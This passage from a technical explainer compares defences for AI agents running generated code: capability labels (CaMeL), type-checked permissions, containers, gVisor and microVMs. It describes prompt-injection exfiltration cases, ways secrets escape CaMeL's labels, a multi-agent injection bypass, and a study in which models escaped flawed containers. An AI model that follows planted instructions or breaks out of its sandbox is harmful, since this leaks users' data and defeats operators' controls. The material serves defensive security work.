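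Agents completed fewer tasks when their permissions expired. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed allowlist. An agent that could not request more permissions than it started with succeeded only 21% of the time. In additional tests on real Python projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a version that never revokes permissions succeeded in all 42. Some contracts had revoked a permission before the agent finished using it.

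### Contracts and shell commands

PORTICO depends on its contracts being correct. If a contract omits a file that the task needs, the agent gets stuck, and if it grants access to the wrong file, PORTICO lets the agent use it. In the main tests, the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation, so the result of zero violations doesn't show that the contracts were correct.

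Eight templates covered all 70 test contracts, which suggests that a team with repetitive work could reuse most of its contracts. But Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long a contract takes to write or whether two people would write the same one. For a one-off job like the sales summary, the contract could take longer to write than the script.

PORTICO also assumes that every action passes through a tool whose effects it can classify. Classifying the effects is easy for a tool that reads one file, but a single shell command can read files, contact servers and start other programs. PORTICO identifies the files and destinations it recognises, and refuses or seeks approval for commands it cannot classify.

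Even the approved test command in the timeout example could bypass PORTICO, because it runs code that the agent has just edited, and that code could open the packaging notes directly. PORTICO relies on a separate sandbox to prevent this. If that sandbox has one policy for the whole run, as the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code usually do, code started by the tests can still reach the serialization file after the file's handle expires.

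PORTICO's approach would suit a script that works through host functions, because the host handles each call. A contract for the sales script could end its permission to post once a post succeeds, which would prevent the script from sending the whole file in pieces through repeated calls to `post_summary`.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. CaMeL builds on an arrangement of two language models that Willison proposed in 2023.

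The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a complete plan as a Python program. It never sees the contents of files, emails or web pages. The quarantined model reads those, but it has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a list of names. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that hidden text that reaches the quarantined model can change that value but cannot give instructions to the privileged model.

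Separating the models protects the plan but not the data that passes through it. Suppose a plan uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in some messages and then sends him a document. A malicious message could make the model return the attacker's address instead. The plan would run as written and send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL deals with this in the interpreter that runs the plan. Like Monty, the interpreter accepts only part of Python, but it also labels every value with the sources it came from and the people who may read it. If the plan combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read the result. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

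Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities. Unlike Hardy's references, which give the program holding them permission to act, the labels restrict what a program may do with a value it already has.

### Labels on the sales script

For the sales summary, the privileged model might write a plan like this simplified one:

```python
sales = read_file("sales.csv")
amounts = query_ai_assistant(
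    f"List the figures in the amount column: {sales}", list[float])
post_summary(f"Total sales: {sum(amounts):.2f}")
```

The second step calls the quarantined model and accepts only a list of numbers in reply. If the sales file's label names the finance team as its readers, `amounts` and the final text get the same label. The policy for `post_summary`, also simplified, compares that label with the people who can see the reporting service:

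```python
def check_post_summary(text):
    if REPORT_AUDIENCE <= text.readers:
        return allow()
    return deny("Part of the audience may not read this text.")
```

The `<=` sign means that everyone in the first group must also be in the second.

The hidden text cannot add a line that steals the private key, because the model that writes the plan never reads the sales file. A user could still paste in such an instruction, as the employee did in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Even then, the key's label would list the user as its only reader, and a policy could stop the plan from sending the key to anyone else. A similar label could have stopped the Cowork leak, if the policy had checked whose account would receive the upload.

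Labels also stay attached when the data changes. Encoding a secret with ROT13, which defeated Rahman and Kim's guard, would not remove its label in CaMeL.

The policy can be too strict, however. If the whole company can see the reporting service, the policy blocks even the total, because the total comes from a file that only the finance team may read. Somebody would have to write an exception for totals. The policy can also be too loose. If only the finance team can see the service, a plan could post the entire sales file there.

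The hidden text might also cause the quarantined model to return the wrong numbers, making the posted total false. The label would not reveal the error, because a correct total would also be labeled as coming from the file.

The privileged model also has to write the plan without seeing the file's columns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) had to add an exact description of each tool's output before agents using CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of their tasks.

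### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's published results for two models. CaMeL stopped all 963 attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and all but one with o4-mini-high.

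The share of user tasks completed varied much more. With o4-mini-high it ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in the office setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about half the tasks in three of the settings but only 1.4% in travel.

In later reruns, CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks with its policies on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two newer models. Each model completed 18 of its 48 runs with the policies on. With them off, one completed 32 and the other 34. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in an older version of AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw itself. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test. Still, a large drop in completed tasks is plausible,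 because some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and act on what it says, which a strict policy forbids.

Planning without seeing the data lowers an agent's success rate even with no policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models using CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks shared among several agents. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which suggests that the drop will shrink as models improve. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

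AgentDojo's attacks have become too weak to show much benefit from CaMeL with recent models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. But *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) points out that OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. The argument for CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

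### Gaps in the labels

Garby and colleagues found ways for a secret to lose its label in CaMeL. Suppose a plan sets the variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false if a bank balance is below a limit. CaMeL labels `rich` as secret only if the change happens. Otherwise, `rich` keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is at or above the limit.

CaMeL can also leak secrets through failed plans. When a policy stops a plan, CaMeL can have the model try again, but the code that does this runs outside the interpreter and does not track labels. Whether a plan failed can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough retries can reveal the whole secret.

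Garby and colleagues built an alternative agent, Randori, and gave a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. Randori lets the model approve some uses of untrusted data while planning, before it has read any of that data. It completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one if both arrive in the same file. One of CaMeL's few published failures was of the same kind.

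Labels can also spread too far. A language model mixes everything it reads, so a cautious system must give each answer the labels of all the text the model saw. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every value has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The problem also affects other systems that label data, such as Fides (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). *Sightline* (2026) tries to work out which inputs an answer depends on. It removed more unnecessary labels than the seven other methods in its test, though its lead over the closest one was not statistically significant.

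Giving sensitive tools to separate agents can also reduce the number of tasks that fail because of labels, according to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). But CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass data to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

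Their solution sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never when instructions and data were also sent separately.

### Checking permissions before the code runs

CaMeL checks its policies as the plan runs, so it may stop a plan halfway through, after some actions have already taken effect. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks every path through the plan before it starts. For example, it can enforce a rule that an agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If some path skips the approval, CaMeLoT sends that path to the model so that it can write a new plan. CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan, because its analysis allows for any loop running any number of times.

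Odersky and colleagues use a programming language's type checker for a similar purpose. In their system, TACIT, agents write programs in Scala 3, whose compiler can track which capabilities each function uses. It refuses to run a program that fails the compiler's checks. *LACUNA* (2026), which describes a related system, likens a function's type to a list of everything the function may use.

Here is a simplified example with the sales file:

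```scala
val sales: Classified[String] = readClassified("sales.csv")

val total  = sales.map(text => addAmounts(text))
val stolen = sales.map(text => network.send(text))
```

`Classified` is a sealed wrapper around the file's text. Its `map` method applies a function to the text inside and seals the result. The function must not use any capabilities, so the compiler accepts the line that adds up the amounts and rejects the one that uses the network. If the program prints `total`, the user sees the number but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. To post the total, the script would need a host function that accepts classified text.

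TACIT's permissions can also expire. A program receives access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to save that access for later. The permission therefore ends at a fixed point in the program, rather than after an outside event such as a passing test, as in PORTICO.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project containing passwords and confidential documents. They ran 120 trials with hidden instructions and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets outright or under a pretext. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed anything when the secrets were in the wrapper. Without the wrapper, MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials where the user asked for them, and Claude did in 2. With the wrapper, Claude still completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90%.

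Writing Scala did not make the agents much less capable. Three models did slightly better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls on simulated customer-service tasks. On a benchmark of real software bugs, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. TACIT's results on AgentDojo differ widely from CaMeL's in some settings, though Odersky and colleagues describe them as comparable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

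Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, does something similar in Haskell. Unlike a CaMeL plan, an ELBA program can read some data and then ask the model for more code. Code the model writes after the program has read untrusted data has fewer privileges. With policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL did.

Ordinary attacks no longer worked on the models Zhou and colleagues tested, so they simulated the worst case by replacing an agent's instructions with the attacker's. ELBA resisted all 735 attacks with each of four models when its policies were on, but between 114 and 310 attacks succeeded when they were off. The policies also blocked legitimate work. With Claude Opus 4.8, they reduced the number of tasks completed under attack from 557 to 312.

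A type checker cannot control other programs that the agent starts. TACIT lets the host list permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues suggest limiting the list to safe ones such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But `sbt` is a build tool that runs code from the project, so an agent that can edit the build files could use it to run anything. Deno's `--allow-run` flag has the same weakness. For security-critical deployments, Odersky and colleagues recommend also running TACIT inside a sandbox.

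## Containers and virtual machines doing the same job

The sandbox that Odersky and colleagues recommend putting around TACIT would usually be a container or a virtual machine. Either can also do the job alone. The host puts the sales file, ordinary Python and pandas in a disposable Linux system, lets the script run unrestricted inside it, and deletes the system afterwards. Nobody has to write host functions, port programs to WebAssembly or teach a model which parts of Python are missing. This is a large advantage for an agent that mostly runs compilers and test suites.

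### How Linux makes a container

Linux has no single feature called a container. Programs such as Docker build one from several kernel features.

Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, a 2026 explainer on shayon.dev, lists eight kinds, which cover the file tree, the process list, network interfaces, user accounts and other resources. A program can have administrator rights inside its container but no special rights outside it.

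Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and disk traffic a container's processes can use, and how many processes they can start. Deno has no good way to prevent a script from filling the machine's memory, but a control group can cap how much the script uses. Control groups don't prevent a script from escaping the container.

Seccomp, which Codex also uses, filters system calls. Linux has roughly 340, and Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 of them. A very simple program needs only 15, but *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a measurement of 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation. A host that always runs the same program can therefore use a strict filter, while a host that runs whatever a model writes has to allow most system calls.

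Every call that passes the filter runs in the host's kernel, which contains tens of millions of lines of C. A bug in the code that handles a permitted call can give the guest code control of the machine.

The sales script could run in a container like this:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --pids-limit 128 \
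  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/task",dst=/task,readonly \
  sales-python python /task/summary.py
```

The folder `task` holds the script and a copy of the sales file, and `sales-python` is an image with pandas installed. The script runs as an ordinary user, cannot write to the disk, and keeps nothing after it ends. The private key is not in the container's file tree. The container has no network access, so the script prints its total and the host posts that text to the reporting service. Without `--network none`, the script would have a normal internet connection, which is Docker's default.

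### gVisor: a second kernel in software

gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, puts another kernel between the guest code and the host's. It runs as an ordinary program on the host, and its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory bugs.

gVisor's documentation explains what happens when a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number. gVisor intercepts the system call, looks in a process table that it maintains itself, and returns the answer without the host's kernel doing anything. Other requests do need the host. gVisor then makes its own system calls, under a strict filter, and never passes on the one the guest code made. A separate helper process opens files on its behalf.

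According to shayon.dev, gVisor reimplements about 200 of Linux's system calls and uses only about 70 on the host. An attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor's kernel and then a flaw in the host's kernel that those few calls can reach. gVisor has had security flaws, so the first step is possible.

On a host that already uses Docker, an administrator can install gVisor and add `--runtime=runsc` to the command above. The sales script would behave the same, but a program that reads the kernel's log would get fake entries from gVisor, such as "Committing treasure map to memory". The more serious limitations are that a program cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not rewritten, and that intercepting every call slows programs that constantly read files or use the network.

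Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat service. The code runs on Anthropic's servers with files that last for one session, so it cannot damage the user's computer, but one customer's code might reach another customer's data or Anthropic's internal systems. Before launch, Anthropic's security staff concentrated on the parts the company had built around gVisor, since gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks.

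### Firecracker: a kernel for each guest

In a microVM, the guest code makes its system calls to its own complete Linux kernel. That kernel runs as if it controlled a physical computer, but the processor's virtualization hardware confines it to its own memory, and the monitor program on the host emulates its disk and network card.

Amazon built the virtual machine monitor Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' small programs. Lambda originally put each program in a container and each customer in a separate virtual machine. Agache and colleagues found that arrangement wasteful, and they disliked choosing between a strict system call filter and one that let customers' programs work. They rejected V8 isolates and similar designs because Lambda customers can upload any Linux program.

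Firecracker emulates only a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU, an older and more general virtual machine monitor, supports more than 40 devices. Firecracker's disk consists of numbered blocks, which the guest's kernel arranges into files. The host never interprets file paths from the guest, so the path-handling bugs that let guest code escape its directory in Wasmtime cannot happen at this boundary. They become possible when a product shares a live folder between the host and a virtual machine, as most products for coding agents do.

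Firecracker also confines its own monitor in case an attacker takes it over. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer restricts the monitor to a nearly empty file tree, gives it private namespaces, and applies a filter that permits 24 system calls. Together these restrictions form something like a very strict container.

### Cowork's virtual machine and the agent outside it

Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Cowork because it wanted a boundary that would always apply and that no user would need to understand. Developers can usually judge whether a shell command is safe to approve, but office workers using Cowork should not have to.

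The first version used the virtualization software built into macOS and Windows. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel and could access only the chosen folder and Cowork's settings folder on the user's computer. The user's passwords stayed in the computer's keychain. The user could make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them. Two of the six main protections worked from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still have worked if code inside the virtual machine had gained full control of it.

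Cowork's agent loop, the program that sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls in its replies, originally ran inside the virtual machine too. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork therefore had no process outside its sandbox that could grant an exception.

This was safe, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left the generated code in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still answer and help fix the fault. It also moved the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine broke the software they depended on, and some needed to connect to a database on the user's computer.

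Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal effect on security, which is fair for generated code because the virtual machine still confines it. However, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that the loop also reads and writes files in the connected folders and fetches web pages, and that the application's own permission system limits what it can reach. A mistake in that system could now expose the rest of the computer. Claude Code's file-reading tool similarly works outside its sandbox.

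Anthropic keeps this local design for existing desktop installations. On the Pro and Max plans, it applies only to tasks that users started on their own device before 6 October 2026.

### What has broken

The clearest recent evidence against containers concerns runc, the program that Docker, Kubernetes and other platforms use to create them (SecurityWeek, *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers*). In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three high-severity flaws in runc. Each let an attacker make runc write to sensitive kernel settings while setting up a container, which could give the attacker complete control of the host. Two other container programs had similar flaws.

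The kernel's isolation features worked correctly in these attacks. The mistakes were in the program that sets up those features, which runs with high privileges. An earlier runc flaw, from January 2024, was even simpler. According to shayon.dev, runc left a file open when it started the guest's program, and the program could use that open file to reach the host's files.

The 2025 flaws matter less for a fixed sandbox than for a coding agent. They depended on how the container's mounts were configured, so a host that uses its own image and settings for every sales script was not exposed. But image build instructions can also configure mounts, and coding agents routinely write those instructions. Running the container without administrator rights, as the command above does, blocked some of the attacks. Sarai also recommends mapping the container's administrator to an unprivileged account on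 the host. LXC is another container system, and its developers already consider containers without that mapping fundamentally insecure.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could often break out of containers that had common configuration mistakes or known flaws. A later model solved nearly all of the paper's public tests.

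Virtual machines and gVisor have a better record in Anthropic's products. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have all been dependable, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed. This is one company's account of its own systems, but it is consistent with the runc flaws, which were also in the code that assembles the sandbox.

### How much code has to be correct

An ordinary container relies on the whole Linux kernel, which it reaches through some 300 system calls. A microVM relies on a hypervisor, which controls the virtualization hardware, and a monitor. Linux's hypervisor, KVM, had about 120,000 lines of code when Agache and colleagues counted in 2020. The monitor QEMU had more than 1.4 million, so a virtual machine that uses it still depends on a great deal of code. Firecracker, a monitor written in Rust, had about 50,000.

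Those figures make Firecracker look slightly better than it is, because it also uses the host's kernel to schedule work, manage memory and read the disk. But it mainly uses the kernel's most heavily used parts, and Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs there.

A JavaScript engine or an interpreter removes the kernel from the guest code's reach, as long as the engine itself has no exploitable bug. V8 has more security bugs than a typical hypervisor. Monty is far smaller than CPython with all its libraries, but it is also new, and an attacker escaped from it in the first bounty round. Size is therefore only a rough guide. Age, testing and the language the developers chose matter too, and so does what lies behind the barrier when it breaks:

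| Design | What limits guest code | What it can run | What a break exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deno | Permission rules that the runtime checks | JavaScript, TypeScript, WebAssembly | Everything the user can reach |
| Wasmtime with WASI | Imports and directory handles from the host | Programs compiled to WebAssembly | The process running Wasmtime, often the host application |
| Dynamic Workers | Stubs, and a V8 isolate | JavaScript, WebAssembly, slower Python | Memory of other isolates in the process |
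| Monty | Functions, objects and mounts from the host | Part of Python, without outside packages | The user's account, if the worker is local |
| Codex and Claude Code | Rules on paths and hosts, which the kernel and a proxy enforce | Most programs on the user's computer | The user's account |
| PORTICO | Handles that expire | Tools whose effects it can classify | Whatever the sandbox beneath it allows |
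| CaMeL | Labels on data | Plans in part of Python | Everything its tools can reach |
| Container | Namespaces, control groups and a system call filter | Almost any Linux program | The host machine |
| gVisor | A second kernel in software | Most Linux programs | A restricted process on the host |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel, behind virtualization hardware | Almost any Linux program | The monitor, which the host can restrict |

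### Pydantic's speed comparison

Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* gives the most detailed published timings for several of these designs. Pydantic makes Monty and so has an interest in the result, but it describes its methods and publishes the script. It took most of the measurements in September 2026 on a Mac with an M3 Max processor. Each test created a sandbox and then ran ten short Python commands in it, as an agent might.

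| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, workers already running | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Standard Python on Wasmtime (WASI) | 16 ms | 180 ms | 200 ms |
| Docker on the same machine | 195 ms | 700 ms | 900 ms |
| Daytona, a hosted sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 1,900 ms |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | 2,700 ms |

The totals are not directly comparable because Monty's worker process was already running when timing began, while every other sandbox started from nothing. Monty takes about 5 ms if the application also has to start its first worker. Other hosts can keep spare sandboxes ready too. Firecracker starts a microVM in about 125 ms, which Agache and colleagues considered too slow for a waiting Lambda customer, so Lambda keeps a small pool of already-running microVMs. One spare is enough for every eight new microVMs needed per second.

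The ten-command test also favours Monty, because Monty remembers variables from one command to the next. The other setups did not, so Pydantic reran all the earlier commands before each new one. Ordinary Python with no sandbox and Python on Wasmtime both took about 180 ms this way, so nearly all of that time went on starting Python ten times. Keeping one Python process open inside a container, as Willison does with MicroPython, should avoid much of Docker's 700 ms.

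Two of the other figures depend heavily on the setup. Docker on a Mac runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a Linux server could give different results. The hosted figure comes from a single provider, Daytona, which Pydantic called from London. Daytona advertises sandbox creation in under 90 ms, but Pydantic could not reproduce that with the default settings. Pydantic estimates that the network accounts for at most 200 ms of the 1,500 ms.

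Even at 5 ms, Monty is by far the fastest. Its speed, like the speed Cloudflare claims for isolates, matters most to a service that runs millions of tiny scripts. A 195 ms startup time is negligible for a coding agent that starts one container in the morning and works in it all day.

### What puts developers off

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Speed was a minor complaint among these users. Only 26 of the 68 (38%) were running their agents in a sandbox, and 35 had never tried one. Many respondents worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among developers in general.

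Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, eight had trouble with network connections, eight resented setting up their tools and logins again, seven found it hard or slow to share files, and four said the sandbox was slow. The numbers are small and the survey was informal, but the results suggest that working in a second computer is inconvenient.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents on Macs, to reduce that inconvenience. It makes the current folder available automatically, copies in the user's Claude Code plugins and skills, and opens a port on the Mac whenever a program in the microVM starts listening on one. A proxy outside the microVM adds the credentials for Claude.

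Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a user can paste an image into the sandbox or keep installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 each, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru passed 12 each. Prasakis did not measure speed, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. He wrote both SideKernel and the tests, which he based on the complaints SideKernel was meant to fix. The tie with Docker Sandboxes is therefore more informative than SideKernel's lead over the other three, because Docker Sandboxes matched SideKernel without that advantage.

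Some of the convenience weakens the sandbox, because a malicious program can open a port and have it appear on the user's Mac without anyone approving it. SideKernel can cut off the internet except for `api.anthropic.com`, but it cannot yet allow a chosen list of sites. Files leaked from Cowork through that address, so SideKernel's proxy needs to reject any key except the user's own.

### Running existing software

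Full compatibility with Linux is the strongest practical argument for a container or a microVM, but it has limits. An agent in a Linux microVM on a Mac cannot test a native Mac application, while an agent under Seatbelt can. Firecracker cannot boot Windows or give a guest direct access to a GPU, although other virtual machine monitors can provide GPU access.

Agents often need to start their own containers, which is awkward inside a container. Developers sometimes turn on Docker's privileged mode to make it work. According to shayon.dev, this switches off the system call filter and device limits, and can leave less isolation than an ordinary container has. A microVM avoids the problem. Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that each of Docker's sandboxes is a microVM with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker. An agent can run `docker compose` there, which Claude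 Code's sandbox does not allow, and the containers it starts can access only the microVM's files.

Readers can no longer reliably tell from a product's name whether it isolates code with a container or a virtual machine. Apple's Containerization software, for example, runs each container in its own small virtual machine. Willison used Apple's containers for one alternative to his WebAssembly sandbox and Microsoft's Quicksand with QEMU for another.

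### Many customers on one machine

Agache and colleagues built Firecracker to run thousands of Lambda programs on one server. It adds less than 5 MB of memory to each microVM, and a server can create up to 150 microVMs a second. Even more V8 isolates can fit on a server, but a flaw in V8 may expose every customer whose code runs in the same process.

gVisor's documentation argues that virtual machines waste memory because the host has to reserve it in advance, while gVisor can take memory and return it as the guest's needs change. That is truer of traditional virtual machines than of Lambda's, because Amazon deliberately promises its guests more than the machine has and relies on their not all needing it at once.

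Spectre attacks threaten gVisor and virtual machines too. Amazon therefore turns off the feature that lets two programs use one processor core at the same time, avoids sharing files between guests and takes several other precautions. A company that runs its own Firecracker installation has to do the same.

Lambda also reuses a microVM for later calls to the same customer's program, and variables survive from one call to the next. That saves time for a program its owner has checked. For generated scripts, a host should start a new microVM for each run, or at least for each user.

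### Monitoring and patching

Companies often install security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer. When their security teams evaluated Anthropic's Cowork, they found that this software could detect one large virtual machine process but nothing inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

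An ordinary container is easier to monitor than a virtual machine, because its programs are also processes on the host. Programs in gVisor are not, but gVisor has its own monitoring feature. Software that watches processes can see no more inside isolates or Monty than inside a virtual machine. But everything important a script does in them passes through a host function, so the host can record, for example, that the script posted a particular summary. That record is more useful to an investigator than a long list of opened files.

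Each design also needs regular patches. A container host must update its kernel, runc and every image, and a microVM host must update the guest's kernel as well. The fix for the 2025 runc flaws took more than 20 patches, and early versions stopped some containers from starting. Amazon always replaces the whole system on a Lambda server with a fresh copy instead of updating it in place, because it learned that individually updated machines in a large fleet gradually become inconsistent with one another. A smaller company can pay a hosted service to do this work, but the generated code and its data then leave the company's network.

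### Combining permissions with a separate machine

This isolation doesn't limit what the guest code does with access it already has. Suppose the host runs the sales script in a microVM that also contains the company's cloud credentials and has an open internet connection. The hidden text can make the script send the credentials and the sales file to the attacker, even if the guest's kernel, the hypervisor and the monitor all work correctly. Cowork leaked a loan estimate this way from an intact virtual machine, even though its network rule was much tighter.

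Permissions reduce what a script can do only while the sandbox works. A script in Monty has no function for reading the private key, but if it escapes from a local worker, it can read the key anyway. Running the sandbox on a separate machine reduces what an escaped script gains. That is why Deno, for example, now sells microVMs with a network proxy and hidden keys.

For the sales script, the host could start a new microVM whose read-only disk holds Linux, Python, pandas and a copy of the sales file. The microVM would have no network card and could reach the host only through a virtual socket, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. SideKernel already uses this kind of socket for its own messages. A small program on the host would accept one message containing a number, write the summary sentence, add the reporting service's password, post the result and close the channel.

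The script could then use any Python package in the image, and even if it took control of the guest's kernel, it would have access only to the sales file and that one message. To reach the password, an attacker would have to break either the monitor or the small program that reads the message. The program is the more likely target because somebody wrote it for this task and few people have tested it. It should therefore do as little as possible and run under an account that can access only the reporting password.

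A coding agent needs more network access because it has to download packages and push changes to Git. The host can run a proxy outside the microVM that allows only a few kinds of request and adds the access keys to them. If several scripts share the microVM, Deno's permission flags or WASI's directory handles can still separate them, so that a script allowed to download packages cannot also read the customer data another script is analysing.
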